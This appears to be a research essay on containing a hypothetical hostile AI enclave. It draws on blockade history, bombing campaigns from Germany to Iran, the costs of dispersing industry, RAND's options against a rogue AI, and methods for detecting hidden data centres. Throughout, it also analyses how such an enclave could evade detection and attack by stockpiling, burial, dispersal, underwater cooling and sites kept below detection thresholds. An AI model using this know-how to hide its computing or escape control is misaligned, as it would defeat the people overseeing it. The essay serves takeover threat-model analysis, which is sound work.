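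Each substitution also makes the next one harder. Broadberry and Harrison describe how Germany, Italy and Japan tried to become self-sufficient before the Second World War. They began with the imports that were easiest to replace or do without, so the remaining imports were increasingly things they could not make at any price, such as oil. Their total imports fell, but losing one more shipload would hurt them more. A nearly self-sufficient enclave would be an extreme case, because it would import only what it had failed to replace.

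### Whether chips are an exception

Advanced chips are probably the best candidate for an indispensable good. AI Impacts noted that only a few firms carry out each step of making them. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and these machines depend on mirrors and lasers from other specialist firms. A factory that loses access to the machines cannot replace them with a larger number of simple tools.

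An enclave would also depend on chips in a way that no blockaded country has depended on a single product. When Germany lost ball bearings, it moved workers to rebuild the supply. The enclave's workers would themselves run on chips, so a chip shortage would leave it with less labour to develop a substitute.

But Olson's argument applies to using chips even if it doesn't apply to making them. An enclave could stop training new models, turn off the copies doing less urgent work and keep its best chips for running power stations and factories. It could also make older kinds of chips with simpler tools, though these would be slower and use more electricity. Binder's model, discussed earlier, suggests that even tenfold increases in the cost of robot bodies and computing would slow an automated economy without stopping it. It is unclear whether older chips would be only ten times worse for this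 purpose.

From the late 1940s, the United States and its Cold War allies restricted exports of advanced equipment to communist countries through an arrangement called CoCom. Broadberry and Harrison report that the restrictions had observable but relatively small economic effects, and that the planned economies lost much more through their own inefficiency. But the Soviet bloc already had a large industry and hundreds of millions of people, and could keep going with worse equipment. CoCom is therefore better evidence about an enclave that can make mediocre chips than about one that can't make chips at all.

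### What a blockade could do to a self-sufficient enclave

A blockade would not directly harm a fully self-sufficient enclave, but it would slow the enclave's growth. In the growth models, slower growth can be enough to keep the enclave from catching up.

The enclave would also have only its own ores. Recycling could sustain a fixed number of machines for a long time. If each round of recycling lost 5% of a metal, for example, about half would remain after 14 rounds, or 140 years if the machines lasted ten years each. But recycling can't supply the metal for twice as many machines. An enclave that had run out of good ore would have to use more energy to mine poorer rock, find a substitute, or stop growing.

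The enclave would also lose access to foreign technology, because it could not easily buy new machines to copy. The CoCom record suggests that spying would make up only part of this loss. The loss would matter little if the enclave was far ahead, but a good deal if the outside world was improving faster.

The enclave would avoid the starvation that blockades caused in Germany and Biafra, because machines don't eat. It would have no hungry population to demand peace or overthrow the government, unless human sponsors or workers lived there. Sanctions could still work if they persuaded the AI systems that their goals were not worth the damage. But Pape found that this rarely works on governments, and nobody knows how an AI system would weigh the damage against its goals.

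Civilians can also help a country withstand a blockade. Broadberry and Harrison found that governments under economic attack protected their armies and industries by shifting the burden to ordinary people, who ate less, wore old clothes and worked longer. This could continue until they had nothing left to give up. An enclave without people would have no such reserve. It could cut back only on computing, maintenance, defence or new construction. In a fast-growing enclave, new construction would be by far the largest of these, so the enclave could slow its growth a great deal before having to neglect its existing machines. A small enclave that was only just replacing what wore out would have almost nothing to cut.

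### The last 1%

Suppose an enclave makes 99% of what it uses, measured by value, and imports the rest. The missing 1% might include a chemical for etching chips or a bearing for turbines. If the enclave can't replace such a part or do without it, the date of its failure depends on the size of its stockpile:

T = S / u

S is the amount in store, u is the amount used each year, and T is the number of years until the store runs out. With 60 tonnes of the chemical in store and 20 tonnes used a year, the supply lasts three years. If the enclave depends on stocks of several such goods, the one with the smallest T runs out first, and larger stocks of the others don't delay that.

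A growing enclave has less time, because its use grows too. If its use starts at u and doubles every d years, the stock lasts

T = d × log2(1 + S × ln 2 / (u × d))

A stock that would last ten years at the present rate of use would last only three if use doubled every year. Doubling the stock would add about 11 months. The enclave could make the stock last the full ten years by not growing, which would give it more time to find a substitute, but a growing outside world would then pull further ahead. If it grew instead, it would have to grow fast enough to find a substitute before the stock ran out.

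After its stockpile ran out and it could no longer make chips, an enclave could keep running on those already installed. If chips last six years, the middle of AI Impacts' estimate, and the enclave's chips are evenly spread in age, half would still work three years after production stopped, and none would after six. With a three-year stockpile, the last chips would therefore fail nine years after supplies were cut off. That might be long enough to develop a substitute, though the enclave would have fewer and fewer chips to do the work.

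The danger grows with the number of missing goods. If an enclave lacks 100 of them and has a 95% chance of replacing each in time, its chance of replacing them all is about 0.6%, assuming the outcomes are independent. At 99% each, the chance rises to 37%. Better chemistry or machine tools would probably solve several problems at once, so these figures are too pessimistic. They also leave out goods that nobody knew were missing, which an enclave might discover only when a machine broke. It could reduce this risk by practising, for instance by refusing all imports for a few years while it could still buy them.

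A small shortfall is also easier to cover by smuggling. Germany needed millions of tonnes of food, but a year's supply of 20 tonnes of a chemical would fit in a single lorry. If smugglers could bring in 15 tonnes a year, the enclave would draw only five from its store, and its 60 tonnes would last 12 years instead of three. The coalition would therefore have to stop nearly every delivery, which none of the blockades of Germany, Biafra, Rhodesia or Russia achieved. It would have a better chance of stopping lithography machines, which are the size of a bus. Their maker sells few, so it can keep track of them and refuse to service any that go missing.

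A foreseeable shortage can also lead to war. In 1941 the United States restricted Japan's oil supply to stop its conquests in Asia. Japan's leaders could either give up those conquests or slowly run out of fuel, and they attacked Pearl Harbor instead. An enclave that could calculate when a vital stock would run out would have a similar reason to strike before then. A coalition that knew the date could wait for the stock to run out, if it was ready to defend itself in the meantime.

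## The record of attacks on dispersed, buried and hardened industry

A blockade can leave an enclave years to replace what it has lost. A coalition that didn't want to wait could bomb the enclave's factories and power stations, and the enclave could try to protect them by dispersing them, burying them or shooting down the attackers. Germany tried all three in the Second World War. Iran, facing far more accurate bombs, has relied heavily on burial.

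### German factories that recovered

The main source on Germany is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945). Its teams of civilians and soldiers followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants and cities, and interrogated almost all the surviving political and military leaders.

The Schweinfurt raids, mentioned earlier as a case of substitution, also show how hard it was to keep a factory out of action. American bombers first attacked the ball-bearing plants on 17 August 1943, and by September output had fallen to 35% of its pre-raid level. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage. But the Americans lost 36 of 200 aircraft in August and 62 of 228 in October, flying beyond the range of their fighter escorts. At the October loss rate of 27%, two missions would destroy about half the force. The Americans suspended such raids and left Schweinfurt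 alone for four months, while Germany dispersed the industry and drew on its stocks. The bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machine tools inside, so repairs were faster than the plants' appearance suggested. Output had returned to its pre-raid level by autumn 1944.

Such losses would matter less to an attacker firing missiles, which can be used only once. If the defenders shot down 27% of the missiles, the attacker could get the same number of hits by launching 37% more.

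The aircraft industry recovered faster still. In late February and March 1944 the Allies hit every aircraft plant they knew of, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 over the whole year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. A new staff under the armaments ministry had split production into small units that bombers could hardly find or hit. Deliveries of the Me 109 fighter had fallen from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, partly because the plants were dispersing. Truck makers fared worse. Three plants built most of Germany's trucks, and the Opel works at Brandenburg never recovered from a single raid in August 1944.

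German industry could absorb so much damage partly because it had a lot of spare capacity. Many factories ran only one shift, and idle machines could replace wrecked ones. An enclave that ran its factories day and night to grow as fast as possible would have no idle machines, so it would have to choose between growth and resilience before it was attacked.

### Fuel and railways

In May 1944 Allied bombers turned to the German plants that made petrol from coal, which were producing 316,000 tons a month. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground construction, but the plants were too large and complex to disperse easily, and the bombers kept coming back.

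At Leuna, the largest German synthetic oil plant, several thousand men restored partial production about ten days after the first raid. The Allies attacked it 22 times over roughly a year, dropping 18,328 tons of bombs. Its output over that period averaged 9% of capacity. On those figures, each raid eliminated an average of about 15 days of full production.

Other industries failed along with the fuel plants. The same plants made much of the nitrogen for explosives and fertiliser, and the largest synthetic rubber factory stopped because it relied on hydrogen from the fuel plant at Leuna. Steel output fell mainly because the mills lost electricity, gas, water and transport, rather than because bombs hit their furnaces.

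The Survey considered the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 at the start of March 1945. Tank production still reached its wartime peak in December 1944. But when Germany massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula early in 1945, they ran out of petrol and the Russians overran them.

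The Allies never made Germany's electricity grid a priority target, because their planners believed that Germany could make up for lost power stations by switching supplies between regions. The Survey concluded that the planners were wrong. Forty-five large power stations held almost 40% of the country's capacity, and secret German minutes recorded officials' fear that the Allies would find out how vulnerable the grid was. An enclave would have even more reason to fear attacks on its power supply, because its workers, as well as its machines, would run on electricity.

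The Survey doubted that any passive defence could save an industry from an enemy that controlled the air. Dispersal brought some immediate relief but left the small plants dependent on trains to carry parts between them. Underground factories escaped direct hits but stopped when deliveries stopped. Germany never moved a substantial part of its war production underground. Both methods worked best while German fighters and guns could still keep the raids infrequent.

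### How much did the bombing achieve?

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008) reports that General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American bombers, supposedly refused to read the Survey. Its staff disagreed about its findings. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed its work on overall effects, later called the bombing of industry, transport and cities "gravely disappointing" in Outlook India's *Corporate Power*. He was surely right about the early raids on factories, but his verdict is hard to reconcile with the Survey's figures for fuel and railways.

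Some later historians think the Survey underrated the earlier bombing too. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that British raids on the Ruhr in 1943 disrupted steel supplies so badly that German arms output stopped growing for most of a year. Richard Overy, in *Why the Allies Won* (1995), compares output with what Germany had planned to make. German officials calculated in January 1945 that, because of bombing, they had produced 35% fewer tanks, 31% fewer aircraft and 42% fewer trucks in 1944 than they otherwise could have.

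This dispute is partly about what to compare wartime output with. Output can rise during a bombing campaign and still be far lower than it would have been in peace. For an enclave trying to outgrow the world, the comparison with peacetime growth matters more, because bombing, like an embargo, could keep it from succeeding just by slowing its growth.

### Fordow, Natanz and Pickaxe Mountain

In the Second World War, only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets in Germany fell within 1,000 feet of them. Bombs are now accurate enough to hit a particular shaft or doorway. The strikes on Iran's uranium-enrichment plants in June 2025 tested whether burying a plant still protects it from bombs this accurate.

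Before the strikes, inspectors had counted more than 20,000 centrifuges at three Iranian plants, according to Iran International. Analysts usually place Fordow, the best protected of the three, 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain. The United States dropped 12 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, its heaviest conventional bombs at 13.6 tonnes each, on Fordow and two on the shallower halls at Natanz. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews had aimed at two of Fordow's ventilation shafts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found damage to Fordow's access roads and one entrance after further strikes the next day.

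The attackers may not have needed to reach the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin so fast that a sudden loss of electricity can wreck them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* therefore counts Israel's penetrating bombs as successful only if they did more damage than the power cut had already done.

Nobody outside Iran could measure the result. The IAEA director's first judgement was that the damage was likely to be very significant (UN News, *Iran-Israel crisis*, 2025). *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) describes widely differing American estimates. President Trump said the sites were obliterated and spoke of a setback of decades, while the defence secretary spoke of years. A leaked intelligence assessment put the setback at a few months, and the Pentagon's spokesman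 settled on one to two years.

Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed plants. In November 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, though the IAEA believed Iran had not moved its stocks from the sites. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that satellite images then showed regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material. War resumed on 28 February 2026, and within days attackers struck the entrances to Natanz again, according to Arab News' *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran’s Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (2026).

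By November 2026 the IAEA was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three plants known to be running in June 2025, and that inspectors still could not account for the uranium.

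So burial did not keep the known plants running, but it may have saved the uranium, and it left the attackers unsure what else had survived. Burial might also protect an enclave's stock of spare chips, which is similarly small and valuable. The enclave would be much less likely to keep a chip factory running in a tunnel, because the coalition could attack the tunnel's power, air and entrances.

Iran has meanwhile been digging deeper. According to Arab News' *Is Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*, parts of Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, may lie 80 to 100 metres under granite. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved centrifuges there in autumn 2025. Researchers at CSIS think even the heaviest conventional bombs would have difficulty reaching them, according to JNS's *US evaluates advanced bunker-busting capabilities as secret Iranian nuclear fortress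 expands* (2026). The Pentagon has ordered prototype work on a bomb that would penetrate deeper.

In the meantime, attackers could collapse the entrances or cut off power, ventilation and roads, as Gulf News' *Pentagon exploring options for Iran's deepest nuclear sites* describes. Ben-Yishai (2026) says in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, a replenished American stock of bunker-busting bombs and aim accurate to within metres.

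Deep construction is also slow. Iran began work at Pickaxe in 2020, and CSIS judged in September 2026 that the site was not yet capable of enriching uranium. An enclave that doubled its industry every year would have 64 times as much after six years, so a shelter large enough for all of its industry at the start would then hold less than 2% of it.

### Power stations, refineries and data centres since 2022

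Ukraine has been defending a whole electricity grid rather than a few secret plants. Russian missiles and drones knocked out about 9 gigawatts of its generating capacity between March and June 2024, according to its government, or around half of the country's peak winter demand. Crews could often restore supply within days by rerouting current or fitting a spare transformer, but wrecked power stations took many months to repair. Ukraine also built concrete shelters around large transformers, which protect them better from drones and fragments than from direct hits by heavy missiles. Much of the replacement equipment came from abroad, including parts of a retired power station in Lithuania, whereas an enclave under blockade would have to make its own.

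Ukraine has hit Russian refineries in return. The refinery at Tuapse, on the Black Sea, stopped after a drone attack in January 2024 and restarted about three months later. Drones struck it again in May. These repeated strikes resemble the campaign against Leuna, but with a few cheap drones in place of hundreds of crewed bombers.

In March 2026, Amazon Web Services said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and urged customers to move their work to other regions. A cloud customer can do that in hours or days if the data survive. An enclave could move its software between its own sites only if it had idle computers at a site the coalition hadn't hit.

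### What dispersal costs

An enclave could make its industry harder to destroy by replacing each large plant with many small ones. Engineers often assume that the cost of a chemical plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so that a plant ten times as large costs only about four times as much. Splitting one plant into *n* smaller ones with the same total capacity then multiplies the cost by

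n × (1/n)^0.6 = n^0.4

Ten small plants would cost 2.5 times as much as one large one, and a hundred would cost 6.3 times as much. If this held for the enclave's entire economy, and that economy doubled every year when concentrated, splitting it ten ways would lengthen the doubling time to about two and a half years. It would then fall behind an outside world that doubled every two years.

The rule doesn't apply equally to everything. An enclave could disperse its solar panels cheaply, because ten small solar farms cost only a little more than one large one. Suppose it needed an average of 100 megawatts and its panels covered ten square kilometres. A bomb that cleared everything within 50 metres would destroy less than a thousandth of them, and destroying them all would take well over a thousand such bombs, perfectly spaced. The attackers would do better to target the cables and transformers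 that collect the current.

The drawbacks of dispersal also depend on what each site makes. Germany's aircraft makers put different stages of production in different places, so every aircraft depended on several railway journeys. If a product has to cross ten links between sites, and each link is independently open 90% of the time, all ten are open at once only about 35% of the time. Stocks of parts at each site would help with short interruptions. Making everything at each site would remove the links, but every site would then need a full set of rare machines, and an enclave that had barely managed to build one lithography machine could not build one for each site.

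### Chips, transformers and heat

A chip factory is probably the hardest plant to protect by either method. It needs very clean air and water, steady power, and hundreds of specialised machines in one building. In February 2021 a winter storm led the utility in Austin, Texas, to cut power to a Samsung chip factory. Nothing had hit the building, but output took about six weeks to return to nearly normal. The next month, a fire in part of a Renesas chip factory in Japan damaged about two dozen machines, and the factory took roughly three months to return to full production. Outside suppliers helped Renesas replace the machines, but an enclave would have to build the replacements itself.

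Stockpiled chips and older, simpler designs would help here, as they would in a blockade, provided the enclave spread its stocks and factories over several places.

Large transformers are simpler than chip factories but still hard to protect and replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes and usually have to stand outdoors or in well-cooled buildings. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, put delivery times in 2024 at 80 to 210 weeks. Much of that is time spent in a queue, so an enclave with its own transformer factory could replace them faster. But if it made ten a year, and one in ten attacking missiles got through and disabled a transformer, a hundred missiles would disable as many as it made in a year. Storing spares in tunnels would help, as would using many small transformers beside the machines they served, though small ones waste more power and need more material for the same capacity.

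Burying a data centre solves neither its power problem nor its cooling problem. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a buried data centre drawing 100 megawatts has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat. Rock conducts heat too slowly to carry this away for long. Cooling the site with water that warms by 10°C would take about 2.4 tonnes of water every second. The heat would have to leave through pipes, ponds or cooling towers that the attackers could bomb, and the computers would have to shut down within minutes of losing their cooling.

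A centrifuge plant like Fordow uses far less power than that, and Fordow still needed ventilation shafts. A nuclear reactor deep inside a mountain could replace the incoming power lines, but it would produce about twice as much waste heat as electricity. The enclave could bury backup computers that ran only in an emergency, with enough stored power and cooling for a few days. Burying the industry it depended on for growth would be much harder.

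### Repairs without rest

Robots might change the arithmetic of bombing by repairing plants faster. Suppose each raid costs a plant *R* days of full production and the attackers want to hold its average output to a share *x* of capacity. The number of raids they need each year is

365 × (1 − x) / R

For Leuna, with *R* at about 15 days and *x* at 9%, this gives 22 raids, the number the Allies flew. If repairs had been three times as fast, the Allies would have needed 66.

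Robots' ability to work without rest would not by itself make repairs three times as fast, because people can work in three shifts. Any repair also includes time spent making parts, moving them and waiting for concrete to harden. If labour accounted for half the repair time and robots did it three times as fast, the repair would take two thirds as long, and the Allies would have needed 33 raids.

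Robots also wouldn't need to take shelter during raids. The Survey found that in 1943 the German steel industry lost more output to air-raid alerts than to bomb damage. Robots could work among unexploded bombs and toxic leaks, and thousands of them could learn a new repair as soon as one had worked it out. But they would need electricity and computing power, which the raid might have cut off. An attacker could also keep drones overhead and strike the repair crews. And however many robots it had, the enclave couldn't repair a lithography machine with broken mirrors unless it could make new ones.

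### An enclave has an address

Bombing requires a target, and there may not be one if a hostile AI system has spread to computers all over the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, considered three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice in that case.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. Near its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and nobody can know how real equipment would respond without testing it. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions,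 spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks this is probably not viable, because the conditions for success are unlikely to all hold at once.

His second option is to shut down the internet. The United States might try to take over the large network providers that route most traffic, or disable the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate those servers are based in the United States. But many providers are abroad, and a capable AI system could use numerical addresses directly. Governments could also disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables, but too many other connections would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to hunt it down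 without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves from machine to machine and occupy computing power that the hostile system could otherwise use. Others would hunt for the hostile system and delete it. He considers these tools somewhat more promising than the other two options, but still highly speculative. A hunter program might need so much independence to succeed that people could not control it. But its owners could give it whole data centres, while the hostile system would have to steal its computing power.

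Vermeer left out missile strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be difficult to carry out globally. He says that when an attacker knows the specific targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. An enclave becomes that kind of target once the coalition has found it.

His three options would work differently against an enclave whose location was known. The electromagnetic pulse from one explosion could cover an enclave the size of South Korea, but it would also harm the neighbours, and an enclave that expected such an attack could protect its electronics in metal enclosures or underground. Long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so a compact site would be less vulnerable than a national grid. Cutting an enclave's known cables would be far easier than shutting down the internet, but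 would do little harm to a site that could run without outside communications. Hostile software would have few ways into an enclave that ran only its own programs.

Missiles and bombs would therefore remain the coalition's most dependable weapons against the site, if they could get through the defences. Destroying the site would not necessarily destroy the AI system, which might have copies on other people's computers. Those copies would again depend on power stations and chip factories they did not control.

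## Evidence on whether an industrial buildup can be hidden

A coalition can't blockade or bomb an enclave until it knows the enclave exists and where it is. An enclave that stayed hidden for long enough might not need good defences until it had the industry to build them. But industry gives off many signals, and most of them get stronger as the industry grows.

### What heavy industry gives off

Heat is probably the hardest signal to suppress. A plant drawing 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, must shed about 1 gigawatt of heat, ten times as much as the buried data centre discussed earlier. Warming a cubic metre of water by 1 °C takes 4.18 million joules, so to carry the heat away in water that warms by 10 °C, the plant needs a flow of

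1,000,000,000 / (4,180,000 × 10) ≈ 24 cubic metres a second

That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. Evaporative cooling towers would need only about 0.4 cubic metres of water a second, but they are large and give off plumes of vapour. If the enclave generated its power on site from fuel or a reactor, the power station would give off roughly another 2 gigawatts of heat. Solar panels would avoid that extra heat, but at the density assumed earlier they would cover about 100 square kilometres, nearly the area of Paris.

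The sea can hide some of this heat. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a data centre drawing 150 to 200 megawatts at a depth of about 35 metres. They calculated that a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the rise in surface temperature to about 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster. A 1-gigawatt site would need either a current five times as fast or five times the width. Heat released at the surface is much easier to detect. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres.

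Satellite pictures show a factory being built before it gives off any heat, as crews clear land, pour foundations and put up roofs. Digging underground hides the building but leaves heaps of rock at the tunnel entrance. Power lines and substations show where large amounts of electricity are going. Traffic is also hard to avoid. A blast-furnace steelworks making a million tonnes a year takes in about 2.5 million tonnes of ore, coal and limestone, enough to fill more than one 5,000-tonne train a day. A nearby mine would shorten the journey, but the enclave would have to hide the mine too.

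Emissions can reveal a plant that nobody has seen. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, had been rising since about 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. But the illegal producers, who were trying to hide only a chemical business, had about six years before anybody published evidence of them.

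An enclave that is not yet self-sufficient must also buy goods from suppliers, who keep records. In 2003, for instance, European authorities intercepted a ship carrying 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes, suitable for centrifuges, that a German firm had sold for use in North Korea. The enclave would leave fewer such records as it made more of its own goods.

An enclave could reduce leaks from people more than any other signal of a buildup, because a factory without workers has nobody to boast about the work, fall out with a manager or sell documents to a spy. At first, though, the enclave would still deal with land sellers, building contractors and human allies, and some of them might become frightened and talk when they understood what they were helping to build.

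### Tracking data centres from outside

Data centres are the part of an enclave's industry that outsiders have tried hardest to count. Epoch AI keeps a public database of large data centres, which started with 13 of the biggest in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Its staff usually hear of a site first from a company announcement, a newspaper or social media, then look for it in satellite images and permits. They learned of Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, from the *New York Times*, and recognised the buildings because they had already studied one in Indiana. They came across other Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

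Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to tell a data centre from a warehouse by looking for cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch AI also uses the cooling equipment to estimate the site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

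Some estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure where one was available, though the researchers had tuned the model partly on those same figures. They think 80% of their estimates of computing power demand are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on it, even though such a building can house tens of thousands of chips.

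Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and those that opened in 2024 or later, and has covered the United States more thoroughly than other countries. But its success with the sites it does cover is weak evidence that it could find a hidden enclave, because the owners of those sites applied for permits, announced their plans and didn't try to disguise the buildings.

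Governments can search more thoroughly, using their own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. The public may find it harder to detect a buildup in future. The Federation of American Scientists' *Now You Don't* (2026) criticises Google for censoring Google Earth imagery at governments' request, arguing that this threatens public scrutiny. The Federation's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its tracking model to companies.

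Outsiders have little time to notice an AI data center before it begins operating. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, while GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years.

### How much computing could stay secret

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI treaties, concludes that outsiders can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners don't try to hide them. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The smallest of these sites draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Their large cooling plant would look unusual on a building that size, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square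 metres have cooling towers.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the detection threshold, can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The threshold of 10,000 comes largely from one test, in which Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Because the test included only four smaller sites, the real threshold could be lower, and intelligence agencies may be better than the program at finding such sites.

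Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger number would be difficult to hide. They get a rough upper limit from sales records. The owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips are known, and the researchers expect further work to trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million. They don't estimate how long a site could stay hidden.

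Other estimates are in the same range. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A reader's comment on the project's blog quotes the project's estimate that China, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, could secretly acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would find them later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the corresponding estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

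A million or more chips would be hard to hide in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 1.5 million would need almost 2 gigawatts, twice as much as the plant in the cooling example. A reactor like those on aircraft carriers could secretly power 100,000 H100s. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the work of 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 megawatts, which is close to the size at which satellites start to miss facilities.

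An enclave could divide its chips among many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. The institute has a reason to be optimistic, because it proposed the treaty that this detection would have to enforce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is less confident that well-hidden sites with strong security would be found, but it also points out that a very scattered network would probably involve many accomplices. An enclave would have fewer accomplices if robots looked after its chips.

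Teague and colleagues think a site on the seabed might escape detection entirely once it is running, but that its construction would be much easier to detect. The site's transformers would hum, but a listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick them up, and ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a site needs. Most carry transponders that report their position. Technicians would also have to keep returning to make repairs. The researchers therefore expect anyone hiding a site to prefer a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

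An enclave would need to replace its computers as well as hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody today could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips, because it would be too large and complex. They expect that to change as the chips needed for dangerous AI become simpler, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. An enclave could put off building a factory and rely on the computers it had already hidden, but it would progress more slowly. The AI Futures Project guesses that an AI project with a tenth of the computing power would improve its software at about a sixth of the speed.

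### What gave secret nuclear plants away

Secret nuclear plants are the best historical comparison, since governments built them knowing that other governments were looking.

| Plant | Construction began | Outsiders identified it | Gap | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exile opposition group, then satellite images |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006–07, after earlier tunnelling | 2009 at the latest | 2–3 years | Western intelligence |
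| al-Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | 1½ years | North Korea showed it to visitors |
| Kangson, North Korea | About 2002 | 2018, in public | 16 years | Intelligence leaks and satellite images |

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which it wrongly described as a plant for making reactor fuel. A few months later the Institute for Science and International Security found the site in commercial satellite images and concluded that Iran was building it to enrich uranium. American intelligence may already have known about the site.

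It is harder to say how long Iran kept Fordow secret. Iran told inspectors that in 2007 it had chosen the site for enrichment, but satellite pictures showed building work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, and American officials said they had been watching it for years. The secret lasted between two and seven years, depending on when Iran began turning the site into a nuclear plant, or less if the American officials were right.

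Syria disguised its reactor at al-Kibar with a false outer wall and roof, so that it no longer looked like the North Korean reactor it was modelled on, and buried the pipes that would bring cooling water from the Euphrates. American analysts noticed the building around 2005 but could not say what it was. The reactor had never run, so it had given off no heat. Israeli agents reportedly identified it in early 2007 by copying photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer.

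North Korea built its enrichment hall at Yongbyon inside a complex that foreign satellites photographed constantly. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was astonished when his hosts showed him what they said were 2,000 centrifuges there in November 2010. Kangson, a suspected enrichment plant near Pyongyang, stood in plain view for about 16 years before analysts publicly named it. American intelligence had reportedly suspected it for much of that time, and some specialists continued to doubt that it was an enrichment plant.

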